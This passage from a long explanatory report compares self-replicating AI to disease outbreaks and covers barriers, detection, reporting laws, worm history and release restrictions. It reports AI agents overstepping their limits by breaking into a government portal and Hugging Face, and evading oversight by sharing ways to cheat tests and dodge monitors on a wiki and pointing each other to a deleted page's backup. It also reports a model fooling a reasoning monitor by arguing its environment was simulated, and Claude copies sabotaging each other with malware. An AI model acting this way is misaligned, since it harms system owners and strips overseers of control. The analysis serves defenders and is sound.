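That is about one escape in every 100 outbreaks of this size. Defenders get this benefit only if they use both barriers together. If they start with one, ten copies escape, and if these pass on whatever helped them, ten doublings bring the population back above 10,000. The first barrier no longer stops them, and a second one added at this point lets another ten through. Doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once because a microbe that resists one drug will probably die from another before it can acquire a second resistance. Researchers build multiple dependencies into engineered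 bacteria for the same reason.

| Defense against 10,000 copies | Expected escapes |
|---|---|
| One barrier | 10 |
| Two independent barriers used together | 0.01 |
| Two barriers used one after the other, with regrowth in between | 10 |
| Two together, when half the copies that beat one also beat the other | 5 |
| Two together, when one copy in 10,000 has an ability that beats both | About 1 |

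The methods in the last two rows depend heavily on safeguards failing independently. Some bacteria have molecular pumps that expel several different drugs, so one mutation can protect them from a whole combination. For an AI system, skill at finding software flaws might defeat both a network filter and the program that watches it. Anthropic found an example when it tested whether its monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because it accepted the faulty argument that the environment was simulated. The model had made the same argument when it failed to stop. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

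Defenders should choose barriers that fail for different reasons. An AI that misleads a monitor with a clever argument still can't send data through an unplugged cable. The scientists at Asilomar similarly combined sealed rooms with weakened bacteria, since any bacteria that escaped through a torn air filter would still be weak.

If 10,000 copies have the same weights and instructions, they may all succeed or fail together. A barrier with a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a flaw that every copy can find would stop all of them 99.9% of the time and none of them the rest of the time. The expected number of escapes is still ten, but a defender who saw no escapes in one outbreak would have learned little about the next model. Selection also could not act on identical copies, because it needs inherited differences.

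### Countermeasures that spread

Boudry expects a long arms race in which defenders would use obedient AI systems to hunt down hostile ones. If the obedient systems had to enter other people's computers to do this, they would be replicators too.

Someone tried this against an ordinary worm in August 2003, when Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia, a worm that appeared a week later, used the same flaw to enter computers, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch, though the patch did not always install. Its author had programmed it to remove itself at the start of 2004. But Welchia searched for new computers so aggressively that it clogged networks, including the one shared by the US Navy and Marine Corps. In September the State Department shut down its network for hours to remove Welchia.

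Welchia resembled the self-spreading vaccines that some biologists want to use in wild animals, and it raised the same problems of consent and recall. An AI version could be harder to control because it would choose its own way into each computer. It would probably need a higher *R* or a shorter generation time to overtake a hostile AI that was already spreading. An expiry date would help only if every copy kept it, because a variant that lost it would outlast the rest.

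An ordinary update service protects computers without releasing a replicator. It sends patches from a central server to owners who have agreed to receive them, and the vendor can withdraw a faulty patch before it reaches everyone. The service can't protect devices whose makers no longer issue updates, but owners can disconnect or replace those devices, and internet providers can block their traffic if they become infected.

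## How would an outbreak of self-replicating AI be detected?

Health officials usually learn of an outbreak from a sick patient, a laboratory result or a rise in a virus's genetic material in sewage, often weeks after the first infection. Each source misses some infections, so public health services use several at once. Most of these methods have at least a partial digital counterpart, but few people have tried to use those counterparts to detect self-replicating AI.

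### Disease surveillance and its digital counterparts

The most basic method is the case report. A doctor who diagnoses measles must tell the local health department, which checks the case against a written definition and looks for more cases. Sentinel sites are a small number of clinics that test and report thoroughly, so officials can follow trends without counting every patient. Wastewater sampling picks up viruses from everyone who sheds them, including people who feel well. Genome sequencing helps show who infected whom, because viruses mutate as they spread and closely related infections share mutations.

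The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, also require a government to tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. An event qualifies if at least two of these are true: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions.

| Method | Digital counterpart | Does it exist? |
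|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Incident reports from AI companies and from victims of break-ins | Yes, but many are voluntary and late |
| Sentinel sites | Decoy machines | Yes for ordinary attacks, but few decoys target AI |
| Wastewater sampling | Checks for unusual computing use at cloud providers | Partly, since providers look for cryptojacking |
| Genome sequencing | Records of the model, notes and software that each copy came from | Only in fragments |
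| Duty to notify | Laws that make companies report serious incidents | In the EU and California, with large gaps |

Public collections of AI incidents differ in what they count. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The OECD's monitor is much broader and draws on news articles. One entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), records the closure of a safety team because it could make future incidents more likely. A health department's count of disease cases would not include an event of this kind.

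Reports based on news articles lack the details an investigator needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Without these records, investigators may be unable to tell whether a copy installed itself or a person installed it.

A decoy machine is a computer that no legitimate user has reason to contact, so almost any visitor is suspicious. If one in 1,000 of the computers that AI copies try to enter is a decoy, the copies have a 95% chance of hitting at least one within about 3,000 attempts. If each copy makes five attempts, defenders would probably get a warning by the time there were 600 copies. The decoys would have to look as if they had enough hardware to run a model, or the copies might ignore them.

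A neglected German wiki for programmers became an accidental decoy in 2026. It had received about 20 edits in a decade before OpenAI's agents filled it with roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its moderators noticed and began deleting pages, but they had no equivalent of a health department to report the posts to.

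Cloud providers could look for the signs that Air and colleagues list, such as very large file transfers, unusual GPU use and newly started programs for running models. But legitimate customers do all these things every day. Checks at cloud providers would also miss household devices and companies' own servers, just as wastewater sampling misses homes that aren't connected to a sewer.

In one respect, it is harder to trace which AI copy came from which than it is with viruses, because exact copies of a weight file contain no mutations. The file can identify only the original model, so investigators would have to rely on other differences between copies. In Air and colleagues' tests, each copy had its own arrangement of files and settings, which might provide clues.

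A copy's own records are less reliable because the copy may be able to alter them. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could rewrite its code, and occasionally did, so they checked each host directly instead of relying on the worm's logs. Defenders would similarly need records from equipment that the AI system couldn't alter.

### Copies that show no symptoms

In 2003 health officials stopped the SARS epidemic without a vaccine, largely by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) found in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* that whether these measures work depends on *R* and on θ, the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any.

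Suppose officials isolate everyone perfectly as soon as symptoms appear. Only silent transmission remains, so each infected person infects *R*θ others on average. The outbreak shrinks if this is below 1, which means that

θ < 1/*R*.

Isolation alone can stop an outbreak if the share of transmission that is silent (θ) is less than two-thirds when *R* is 1.5, or less than one-third when *R* is 3. Fraser and colleagues estimated θ at less than 11% for SARS, with *R* at about 2 to 4, so isolation could work. For pandemic flu they estimated θ at 30% to 50%, which makes it much harder to control.

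Isolation is never perfect. If it prevents a share ε of the transmission that would occur after symptoms appear, *R* falls to *R*(1 − ε + εθ), where θ is the share of transmission that occurs before symptoms. With *R* at 1.5 and ε at 75%, θ must be below 56% to bring *R* below 1. Tracing and quarantining contacts can prevent some of the remaining transmission by reaching people before they become ill.

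For an AI copy, a symptom is anything that leads someone to notice it, such as a slow computer, a high bill or a security alert. Fraser and colleagues note that a delay between symptoms and isolation always increases θ. For AI, θ is therefore the share of new copies made by copies that nobody has yet noticed and disconnected.

Suppose defenders never notice half of the copies, and these spread as much as the rest would if left running. With *R* at 1.5, defenders must disconnect the other copies before those have made a third of the copies they otherwise would to stop the outbreak. If more than two-thirds of copies go unnoticed, defenders can't stop the outbreak by disconnecting the visible ones, however quickly they act. They would have to reduce *R* in some other way, such as by patching computers or dividing networks.

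Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If each attempt took an hour, a copy could try 240 targets in that time, provided it could find that many, so most of its spread would happen before detection.

Testing can partly replace watching for symptoms. Li and Tay explain that symptom screening alone could not contain COVID-19, because infected people could spread the virus before they felt ill. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, point out that widespread testing can find people with mild symptoms or none. Testing computers is easier than testing people, since a company can scan all its machines overnight.

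False alarms limit this advantage. Suppose 100 of a million GPU servers run an unauthorized copy, and a scan finds 99 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. The scan produces about 1,100 alerts, and only one in 11 is real. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* describes a similar problem in medicine, where tests used on uninfected people delay the discovery of people who spread the disease without symptoms.

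Defenders should also be careful about when they estimate θ. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* warns that θ rises as isolation improves. Suppose *R* is 1.5 and θ is 30%, so each copy makes 0.45 others before someone notices it and 1.05 afterward. If defenders prevent 80% of the later copies, 0.21 remain, *R* falls to 0.66, and θ rises to 68%. Someone who compared this figure with the original limit of two-thirds would conclude that isolation could not stop the outbreak, even though it was already shrinking.

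### What a delay costs

While hosts are plentiful, a delay multiplies the number of active copies by *R* raised to the number of generations that fit into it. The worm in the Toronto-led experiment averaged 5.1 generations in seven days, or about 1.4 days each. With *R* at 1.5, a week's delay leads to

1.5^(7/1.4) = 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as many copies.

Air and colleagues' chain of three copies took 161 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. At that speed and with the same *R*, the number of copies would double about every 90 minutes.

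| Delay | Growth with a generation time of 1.4 days | Growth with a generation time of 54 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.1 times | 15 times |
| 1 day | 1.3 times | About 50,000 times |
| 7 days | 7.6 times | Hosts run out |
| 10 days | 18 times | Hosts run out |

These figures assume that each copy makes all its new copies exactly one generation time after it starts. Fraser and colleagues give a different approximation, in which the doubling time is the generation time multiplied by 0.69/(*R* − 1). For the faster chain, that gives about 75 minutes instead of 92, because it allows for some copies reproducing early, so that their descendants also start reproducing sooner.

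Either method could greatly overstate the real speed. The researchers had given the agents in the faster chain their targets, and the Toronto worm at first added copies at a roughly constant rate. If that rate stayed constant, a week's delay would add a fixed number of copies instead of multiplying the total by eight.

Delay also makes an outbreak harder to contain. If defenders reduce *R* to 0.8 when there are 100 active copies, the total reaches about 500. If they start a week later, with 760 active copies, it reaches about 3,800.

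Faster spread also makes contact tracing less effective. Thompson and colleagues explain that when the generation time is short, contacts may have infected others before tracers reach them. Network equipment can record every connection, so software could trace an AI copy's contacts much faster than a health worker can interview a patient. But at 54 minutes per generation, the software would have to find and disconnect those contacts without waiting for a person to approve each step.

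### Rana and Singh's proposal

In July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI systems so that developers would look for danger before an outbreak. An assessor would look for their five properties: replication without human help, inherited changes, a source of variation, selection, and access to outside systems.

Developers of "high-impact agentic systems" would also have to keep lineage records, which show how each version of a system descends from earlier ones. The records would cover prompts, memories, tools and settings as well as changes to the model. Genome sequencing lets researchers reconstruct a virus's descent after an outbreak. Lineage records would serve the same purpose for AI, but developers would write them in advance.

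Rana and Singh would then allow a system to be released only if it met fixed thresholds. The system could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It would have to run in a sandbox and pass shutdown tests the developer specified beforehand. Each variant would carry a revocable digital signature, and an independent log would record its riskiest actions.

Most of these thresholds are yes-or-no rules, which are easier to enforce than a vague warning but still need careful definitions. For example, a system might break the rule against deploying itself if it adds copies to a company's own cluster when traffic rises, as models did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. An assessor would have to decide whether a standing permission from the company counts as supervision.

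Rana and Singh call for audit standards but don't say who should do the auditing. Developers have the best access to their systems but also a financial interest in passing the audit, and outside evaluators may depend on the developer's goodwill for access. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI brought in three outside researchers after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company limited their investigation to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days on site. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups need to stay on good terms with the company to keep their access.

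The proposal works best for a system that one company runs throughout its life. An open-weight model may lack most of the five properties at release and gain them later, when someone else adds memory, tools and a harness. That person may keep no lineage records and can remove any signature check. The developer could still test the model with a strong harness before release, and cloud providers could refuse to run unsigned agents. Neither measure would stop a model that was already public from running on a hijacked television box.

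### How quickly did people learn of incidents in 2026?

In an incident that shows where delays can occur, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending. The agent did not copy itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, based on documents the government released to parliament.

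| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Government staff see the email during a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
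| September 19 | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, in a review of billions of past runs, and at least 29 more days to tell the government. In 29 days, a replicator with an *R* of 1.5 and a generation time of 1.4 days could grow more than 4,000-fold if there were enough hosts. The government then took nine days to tell its most senior officials. Under the International Health Regulations, each country must keep a contact point that others can reach at any time, which an inbox checked once a day does not provide.

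Australian agencies had not noticed the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that an inquiry would examine why. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent accessed personal information, so the harm was small. But the agencies might also have missed a more dangerous intruder.

OpenAI was also slow to notice or disclose other incidents. iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company took a week to notice that its agent had spent days hacking another company. The public learned of the wiki incident from outside researchers. According to Nolan, the agents had used the site for about two months to share ways of cheating on tests and avoiding human monitors. When moderators began deleting pages, one agent told the others how to find a backup.

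OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident similar to cases it had already shared, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior (statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI then created a voluntary disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under it, in September. Four more followed in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

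The growing number of reports doesn't necessarily mean that AI agents are misbehaving more often. Li and Tay cite a review of 212 human viruses in which the apparent rate of emergence partly followed improvements in testing and surveillance. OpenAI found old incidents because it searched old records. A company that searched less would have reported fewer, so comparing companies by incident count could penalize the most careful one.

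### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes the broader duty, requiring companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Nolan reports a deadline of 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* attributes the deadlines to the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

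An escaping replicator would probably fall under the EU rules, but the reporting deadline starts only when the company learns of the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have met that deadline and still reported nearly two months after the breach. The rules are less clear about warning signs. The Next Web notes that the wiki incident was not obviously a security breach or a case of serious harm. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

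Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If a model quietly copied itself, and its copies did the same, the developer might therefore not have to report it until someone was hurt. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US laws passed so far would not cover incidents like the one on the wiki.

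Both laws focus on large models. The EU presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 27 billion parameters, like the one that copied itself across three continents, would need more than 60 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold and more than 600 trillion to reach California's. Alibaba reported training its earlier Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but until it does, the model's developer may have no duty to report that copies are spreading.

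The owners of infected computers may have to report first. Under a separate EU law on cybersecurity, hospitals, power companies and other important organizations must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. These warnings could reveal an outbreak sooner than either AI law, although the organizations might at first report it as an ordinary break-in.

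## Where does the comparison between biological and digital spread fail?

No one has reported a self-replicating AI spreading outside a laboratory, so ordinary computer worms are the best available test of the comparison with disease. The four worms below all exploited flaws in Microsoft software, and Microsoft had released a patch before each one appeared.

### How four computer worms spread

The Code Red worm looked for new hosts by trying random internet addresses. Every copy of the first version, released in July 2001, worked through the same list, so the copies kept trying the same computers. On July 19 a version appeared that gave each copy its own list. According to CAIDA, a research group in San Diego that measures internet traffic, this "seemingly minor change" led to more than 359,000 infections in less than 14 hours.

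The number of computers infected by the worm doubled about every 37 minutes. At that rate, one infection becomes 359,000 in a little over 11 hours, which is close to what happened. The standard epidemic model also correctly describes how growth slowed as copies met more hosts that were already infected or immune. But the transmission rate is an input to the model, so nobody could have used it to predict that a small edit would turn a weak worm into a very successful one.

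Slammer, released in January 2003, was far faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected computers initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. It was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data, so an infected machine could send copies without waiting for replies. Three members of the team had predicted such fast worms on theoretical grounds. The epidemic model fitted the early data extremely well but failed once the worm's copies filled the network connections they spread through. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the team's fuller account, adds that many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread.

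Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected several million computers. Its copies looked for instructions at web addresses that changed every day. A group of companies and internet registries took control of those addresses, which cut off the worm's operators but did not remove the worm from infected computers. Six years later, nearly a million computers still had it.

The standard epidemic model predicts that an infection will persist this way only if hosts can be reinfected, but uneven cleaning could also make it persist. Suppose a worm infects ten million computers and stops spreading. Every six months, the owners of nine million of them clean half of those still infected, while the owners of the other million never clean theirs. After six years, about 2,200 of the nine million are still infected, along with all of the other million. An average duration of infection would hide this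 difference between the two groups. AI copies could persist in the same way on television boxes that nobody maintains.

Epidemic models have no counterpart to the way the WannaCry worm was stopped. Before it encrypted a computer, the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and it shut down if it got an answer. In May 2017 the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address and registered it, without knowing what would happen. Halstead and Righetti (2026) say in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that this accidental kill switch halted the attack after seven hours. Health officials have no comparably cheap way to cut a virus's transmission almost to zero worldwide. Altered versions of the worm without the check spread for years afterward, although most had a damaged file that kept them from encrypting anything.

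### Differences that make AI copies harder to control

A pathogen has to travel with a person, an animal or an object, whereas a program can reach another continent in seconds. New Zealand kept COVID-19 out for long periods by closing its borders, but a country could keep out a self-replicating program the same way only by cutting itself off from the internet. Borders still slow the defenders, who need legal authority over each computer. The Decoder reports that Palisade Research expects this to be a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut down a rogue agent.

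Self-replicating AI would not necessarily spread as fast as the Slammer worm, however. A computer with a connection of 100 megabits a second could in principle send out Slammer 30,000 times a second. Over the same connection, the largest model that Air and colleagues used, at 119 gigabytes, would take more than two and a half hours to send once. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies on household devices to double over a period of days, much as COVID-19 cases did in many countries in early 2020. People could do a lot in that time if they had noticed the outbreak.

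Deliberate variation is a clearer disadvantage for defenders. Most mutations in a virus are useless or harmful to it, but a programmer can find out why one version failed and fix the flaw, as someone evidently did with Code Red. Wassenaar and Blaser observed that variants quickly follow any successful worm. They also noted that the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 spread the same way Melissa had a year earlier and did even more damage, so defenders don't always learn as fast as attackers.

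Attackers can also choose whom to infect and when. They can pick hospitals, wait for a holiday weekend and start an outbreak in many places at once. Natural pathogens can't do any of this, though a bioterrorist could. Halstead and Righetti report that individual hackers regularly released worms from 1998 to 2005, some of which infected tens of millions of systems. But police can arrest attackers, and some attackers want to limit the damage. In 2017, Russia aimed the NotPetya worm at Ukraine, but it also caused severe harm in other countries.

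The least familiar difference is that a self-replicating AI may be able to plan. SecurityWeek describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one Claude model each had to translate a shared program into a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, each copy concluded that the others were deliberately blocking it. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts to shut down rival processes and used self-replicating malware against each other.

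In the experiment, the agents misjudged their situation and wasted effort fighting copies of themselves. An AI system that saw defenders as obstacles might treat them the same way, which no virus can do. The result is also somewhat reassuring, because a large group of AI copies would not necessarily cooperate, even if they all had the same weights.

### Differences that make them easier to control

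The need for costly computing power is probably the main natural limit on self-replicating AI today. Slammer could run on any server with the flaw it exploited, but some leading AI models may have more than five trillion parameters, according to Nolan, and have to run in data centers. This limit will weaken as small models improve. The one-billion-parameter model that Saxton tested was a 768-megabyte file, and the computer that controlled Saxton's lights kept working normally while running it. The model was too unreliable to be a good replicator, but a better one of that size might run for a long time without the computer's owner noticing.

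Defenders can also switch off an infected computer and rebuild it from a backup, which doctors can't do with a patient. The Slammer worm existed only in a computer's working memory, so a restart removed it, although an unpatched machine could be reinfected within minutes. Recovery is harder if the backup also contains the self-replicating program or if the host is a hospital system that has to keep running.

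A software company can send a repair to every host at once, but all four worms spread among computers whose owners had not installed an existing patch. A repair can also do harm, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Wassenaar and Blaser compare such self-inflicted damage to autoimmune disease, citing a hoax virus warning that persuaded people to delete healthy files.

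Central points of control can help defenders stop digital spread. Domain registries helped against the Conficker worm, internet providers can block traffic, and cloud companies can close accounts. An AI worm might carry its weights with it or, as Zhou and Freeman note, download them again from a public website at each new host. With downloading, infected machines wouldn't have to send enormous files, but the website's operator could block the downloads. A worm that carries everything avoids this weakness, but its transfers are slower. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, quotes Guan and colleagues' statement that "no single point of control can be taken offline" to stop their worm. This is true of their design but not of every possible AI worm.

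Exact copying helps defenders because once they find one copy, they can search for the same weight file everywhere, and a line of exact copies can't evolve resistance. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so identical copies can behave differently. Clark quotes Guan and colleagues, who say this helped their worm because different copies retried hosts that had resisted earlier attempts, each with a new line of reasoning.

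| Difference from a pathogen | Effect on control | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Distance hardly matters, and spread can be very fast | Harder | Large weight files and slow hardware can stretch the doubling time to days |
| Copies are exact | Mixed | One search can find every weight file, but identical copies can still behave differently |
| People or AI systems can design variants | Harder | A badly chosen change can make a replicator worse |
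| Each copy needs a lot of computing power | Easier | Small models are improving quickly |
| One fix can reach every host | Easier | Many owners delay it, and a faulty fix also reaches every host |
| Owners can switch off or rebuild hosts | Easier | Some services can't stop, and neglected devices may have nobody to clean them |
| Cloud, network and web address providers can intervene | Easier | A designer can avoid depending on them |
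| Human attackers choose targets and timing | Harder | Police can arrest attackers, and some attackers want limited damage |
| The replicator may be able to plan | Harder | Its plans may be mistaken, and copies may work against each other |

The differences that help attackers require no one else's cooperation, but those that help defenders mostly depend on preparation. Someone has to install the patch, keep a clean backup and know whom to call at the cloud company.

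### Does the history of malware show that the danger is limited?

Boudry regards computer viruses as the closest analogue to feral AI. Malware and its opponents have been in an arms race for decades "without producing truly catastrophic outcomes", and defenders have always adapted before malware infected every computer. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. He thinks feral AI could threaten human survival only if one system improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible.

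The record does support Boudry on extinction. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion, or only about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year.

But Slammer infected nearly every computer it could before defenders responded. It spread no further because it could exploit only one flaw, in database software that most computers didn't run. An adaptive worm like the Toronto-led team's is less limited than fixed code because it can exploit many different flaws. Defenders will have adaptive AI too, and nobody yet knows which side will benefit more.

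The relative calm since 2005 also depends on a shortage of skill. Halstead and Righetti argue that better security has left major worms mostly to states, because few other attackers can produce an "elite exploit", their term for attack code that gives extensive control over widely used software without any action by the victim. The attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti estimate that if AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such exploits themselves in three months, expected damage from the first major worm attack would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The estimate is rough because it draws on a survey of about 20 people, and it excludes the most adaptive kind of AI worm, which changes its own code after release.

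Luck also played a part, since WannaCry might have gone on much longer without its accidental kill switch. Even if the risk had stayed constant since the first major internet worm in 1988, 38 years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 8%, by the same rule that applies to laboratory accidents. Past survival is even weaker evidence about a new kind of replicator.

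Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but there are exceptions. A fungus that infects the skin of amphibians has contributed to the presumed extinction of about 90 species. On Christmas Island, a native rat died out soon after ships brought black rats carrying a blood parasite. A pathogen that depends on one species usually runs out of hosts to infect before it can kill them all, but these two could survive in other species that tolerated them. Boudry acknowledges that humans, who hunted several large animals to extinction, are an exception among predators. He attributes this to humans' far greater intelligence, but expects feral AI to face well-behaved AI of similar ability.

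A more basic problem with applying the argument to people is that the host of an AI copy is a computer. Even a perfectly restrained parasite would only have a reason to keep computers running. It would need people to supply electricity and repairs, which is some protection against a general collapse, but it could steal their money or read their medical records without losing a host. Restraint also has to evolve, and a designed worm may have none. NotPetya, for example, made its hosts' data permanently unreadable.

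Boudry's arms race is therefore a reasonable expectation for the long run, but individual outbreaks could still be very damaging, and defenders may not keep up while attackers are gaining new abilities.

### What would count as harm?

Epidemiologists can estimate the harm from a disease by multiplying the number of infections by the share of infected people who become seriously ill or die. AI copies have no such share, because copying a file does not in itself hurt anyone. The computer worm Code Red had more than four times as many known infections as another worm, Slammer. But Slammer disrupted airline flights, cash machines and an emergency call center near Seattle by overloading networks, even though it carried no harmful instructions.

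A harmful AI outbreak could consist of several things:

- **Theft of computing power.** This may be the smallest cost. If copies took over a network like Kimwolf, with its two million hijacked devices, renting the same computing power would cost about $1 million a year. Replacing two million devices at $55 each would cost $110 million.
- **Damage to data or services.** WannaCry and NotPetya did most of their harm this way. British hospitals canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments because of WannaCry, a loss that an economic total hardly captures.
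- **Further attacks.** Copies could commit fraud, steal secrets or flood other computers with traffic, so most of the victims might never host a copy.
- **The cost of the response.** Blocking Slammer's traffic was cheap because little else used the same channel. Moore and colleagues warn that if the worm had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did.
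- **Harm that comes later.** Moore and colleagues also point out that a cleverer worm could have stopped searching after ten minutes and stayed hidden on more than 75,000 machines until someone used it.

Copies that do nothing harmful still matter because their owner can send new instructions, and copies without an owner may change. The number of active copies is a useful measure of how hard an outbreak will be to end, but a poor measure of how much harm it is doing. A hundred copies in hospital networks could do more harm than 100,000 on television boxes. Investigators would need to record the number of copies, the harm they are doing, and what they can reach.

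Thresholds based on damage alone are crossed too late to help with containment, because a self-replicating AI could spread beyond anyone's ability to remove it before it caused any measurable damage. Halstead and Righetti note that California's AI law uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion. WannaCry would roughly reach the first threshold, and neither it nor NotPetya would reach the second.

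### Which borrowed ideas still work?

Ideas that depend only on who infects whom carry over well to digital spread. The reproduction number works for computer worms as it does for measles, as long as analysts update it when the code or the network changes. Isolating hosts, dividing networks, looking for early cases and combining barriers that fail for different reasons all still make sense. Uneven spread and repeated introductions matter at least as much for AI as for biological viruses.

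Vaccination carries over only in the weaker form of patching, and quarantine only if someone inspects or wipes the computer.

Ideas that depend on the biology of hosts or the slowness of evolution mostly fail when applied to self-replicating AI. Closing borders offers little protection, recovery does not bring immunity, and a replicator's need for hosts is no reason to expect it to become milder. Analysts also cannot infer the harm from the number of infections. Some of the best digital defenses, such as taking over a web address or refusing to supply a weight file, have no equivalent in public health, so defenders who relied only on epidemiology would miss them.

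## Should the release of AI models be restricted as a precaution?

Most of the dispute about precaution concerns publishing a model's weights, which a company can't take back the way it can withdraw an online chatbot. Governments could also limit what AI agents may do, which experiments researchers may run and what they may publish. Some of these limits have much greater downsides than others, so a good argument for one may be a poor argument for another.

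| Activity | What a limit could prevent | What it would miss | Can anyone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing model weights | Stronger models that anyone can run and change | Models that are already public | A government can lift a ban, but nobody can recall weights |
| Letting agents obtain computing power | Agents that rent servers or start copies without approval | Copies on hijacked computers | Yes, by changing the agents' permissions |
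| Building replicators for research | Accidental escapes and theft of working code | Criminals who build their own | Yes, unless a replicator escapes |
| Publishing the results of that research | Easy imitation of a working design | People who work out the design themselves | Researchers can publish details later, but can't withdraw them |

Limits on agents are the easiest to adjust. A company can make an agent ask a person before it rents a server, then relax the rule if people approve nearly every request, or tighten it if agents keep making unwanted copies of themselves. There is already some reason for such a rule. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Anthropic's agents attacked each other in an experiment the company designed to mirror behavior it had seen in real use. But a criminal running an open-weight model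 would leave the rule out.

### What Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to interrupt evolution by controlling copying, inheritance and selection. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, proposes measures that "gate replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and reshape selection pressures". The Brighter Side of News gives more detail. A person would have to approve any step by which a system deployed or hosted itself. Reviewers would check the origins of adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior) and merges (combinations of several models' weights). Routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. The researchers also want licensing, staged releases, audits, stronger safeguards against abuse, ways for people to override a system, and more research on how models work inside.

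The comparison with genetic material makes most sense for adapters. Bacteria pass each other small rings of DNA that can carry resistance to an antibiotic. Someone can similarly train an adapter that stops a model from refusing requests, and anyone with the same model can add it. Reviewers would therefore have to look at the variants as well as the original model. Hugging Face, which hosts well over a million models, could check what people upload, but nobody could check files that people send each other directly.

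*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper, proposed that evolving robots should reproduce only in a central facility, where staff could test each new robot, limit the number built per day and shut down production. These robots need a factory, whereas copying an AI model takes only a disk and a network connection. Central control is therefore practical for weights a company keeps on its own servers, but close to impossible for weights it has published.

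Restricting the release of AI models would also burden legitimate users. The 2012 paper *Embodied artificial evolution* suggested isolating evolving machines as laboratories isolate dangerous microbes, but acknowledged that isolation would defeat the purpose of machines meant to work in the outside world. A hospital may run an open-weight model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. If every copy needed approval from a central authority, the hospital would need permission to run the model on another server.

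### The case for restricting open weights

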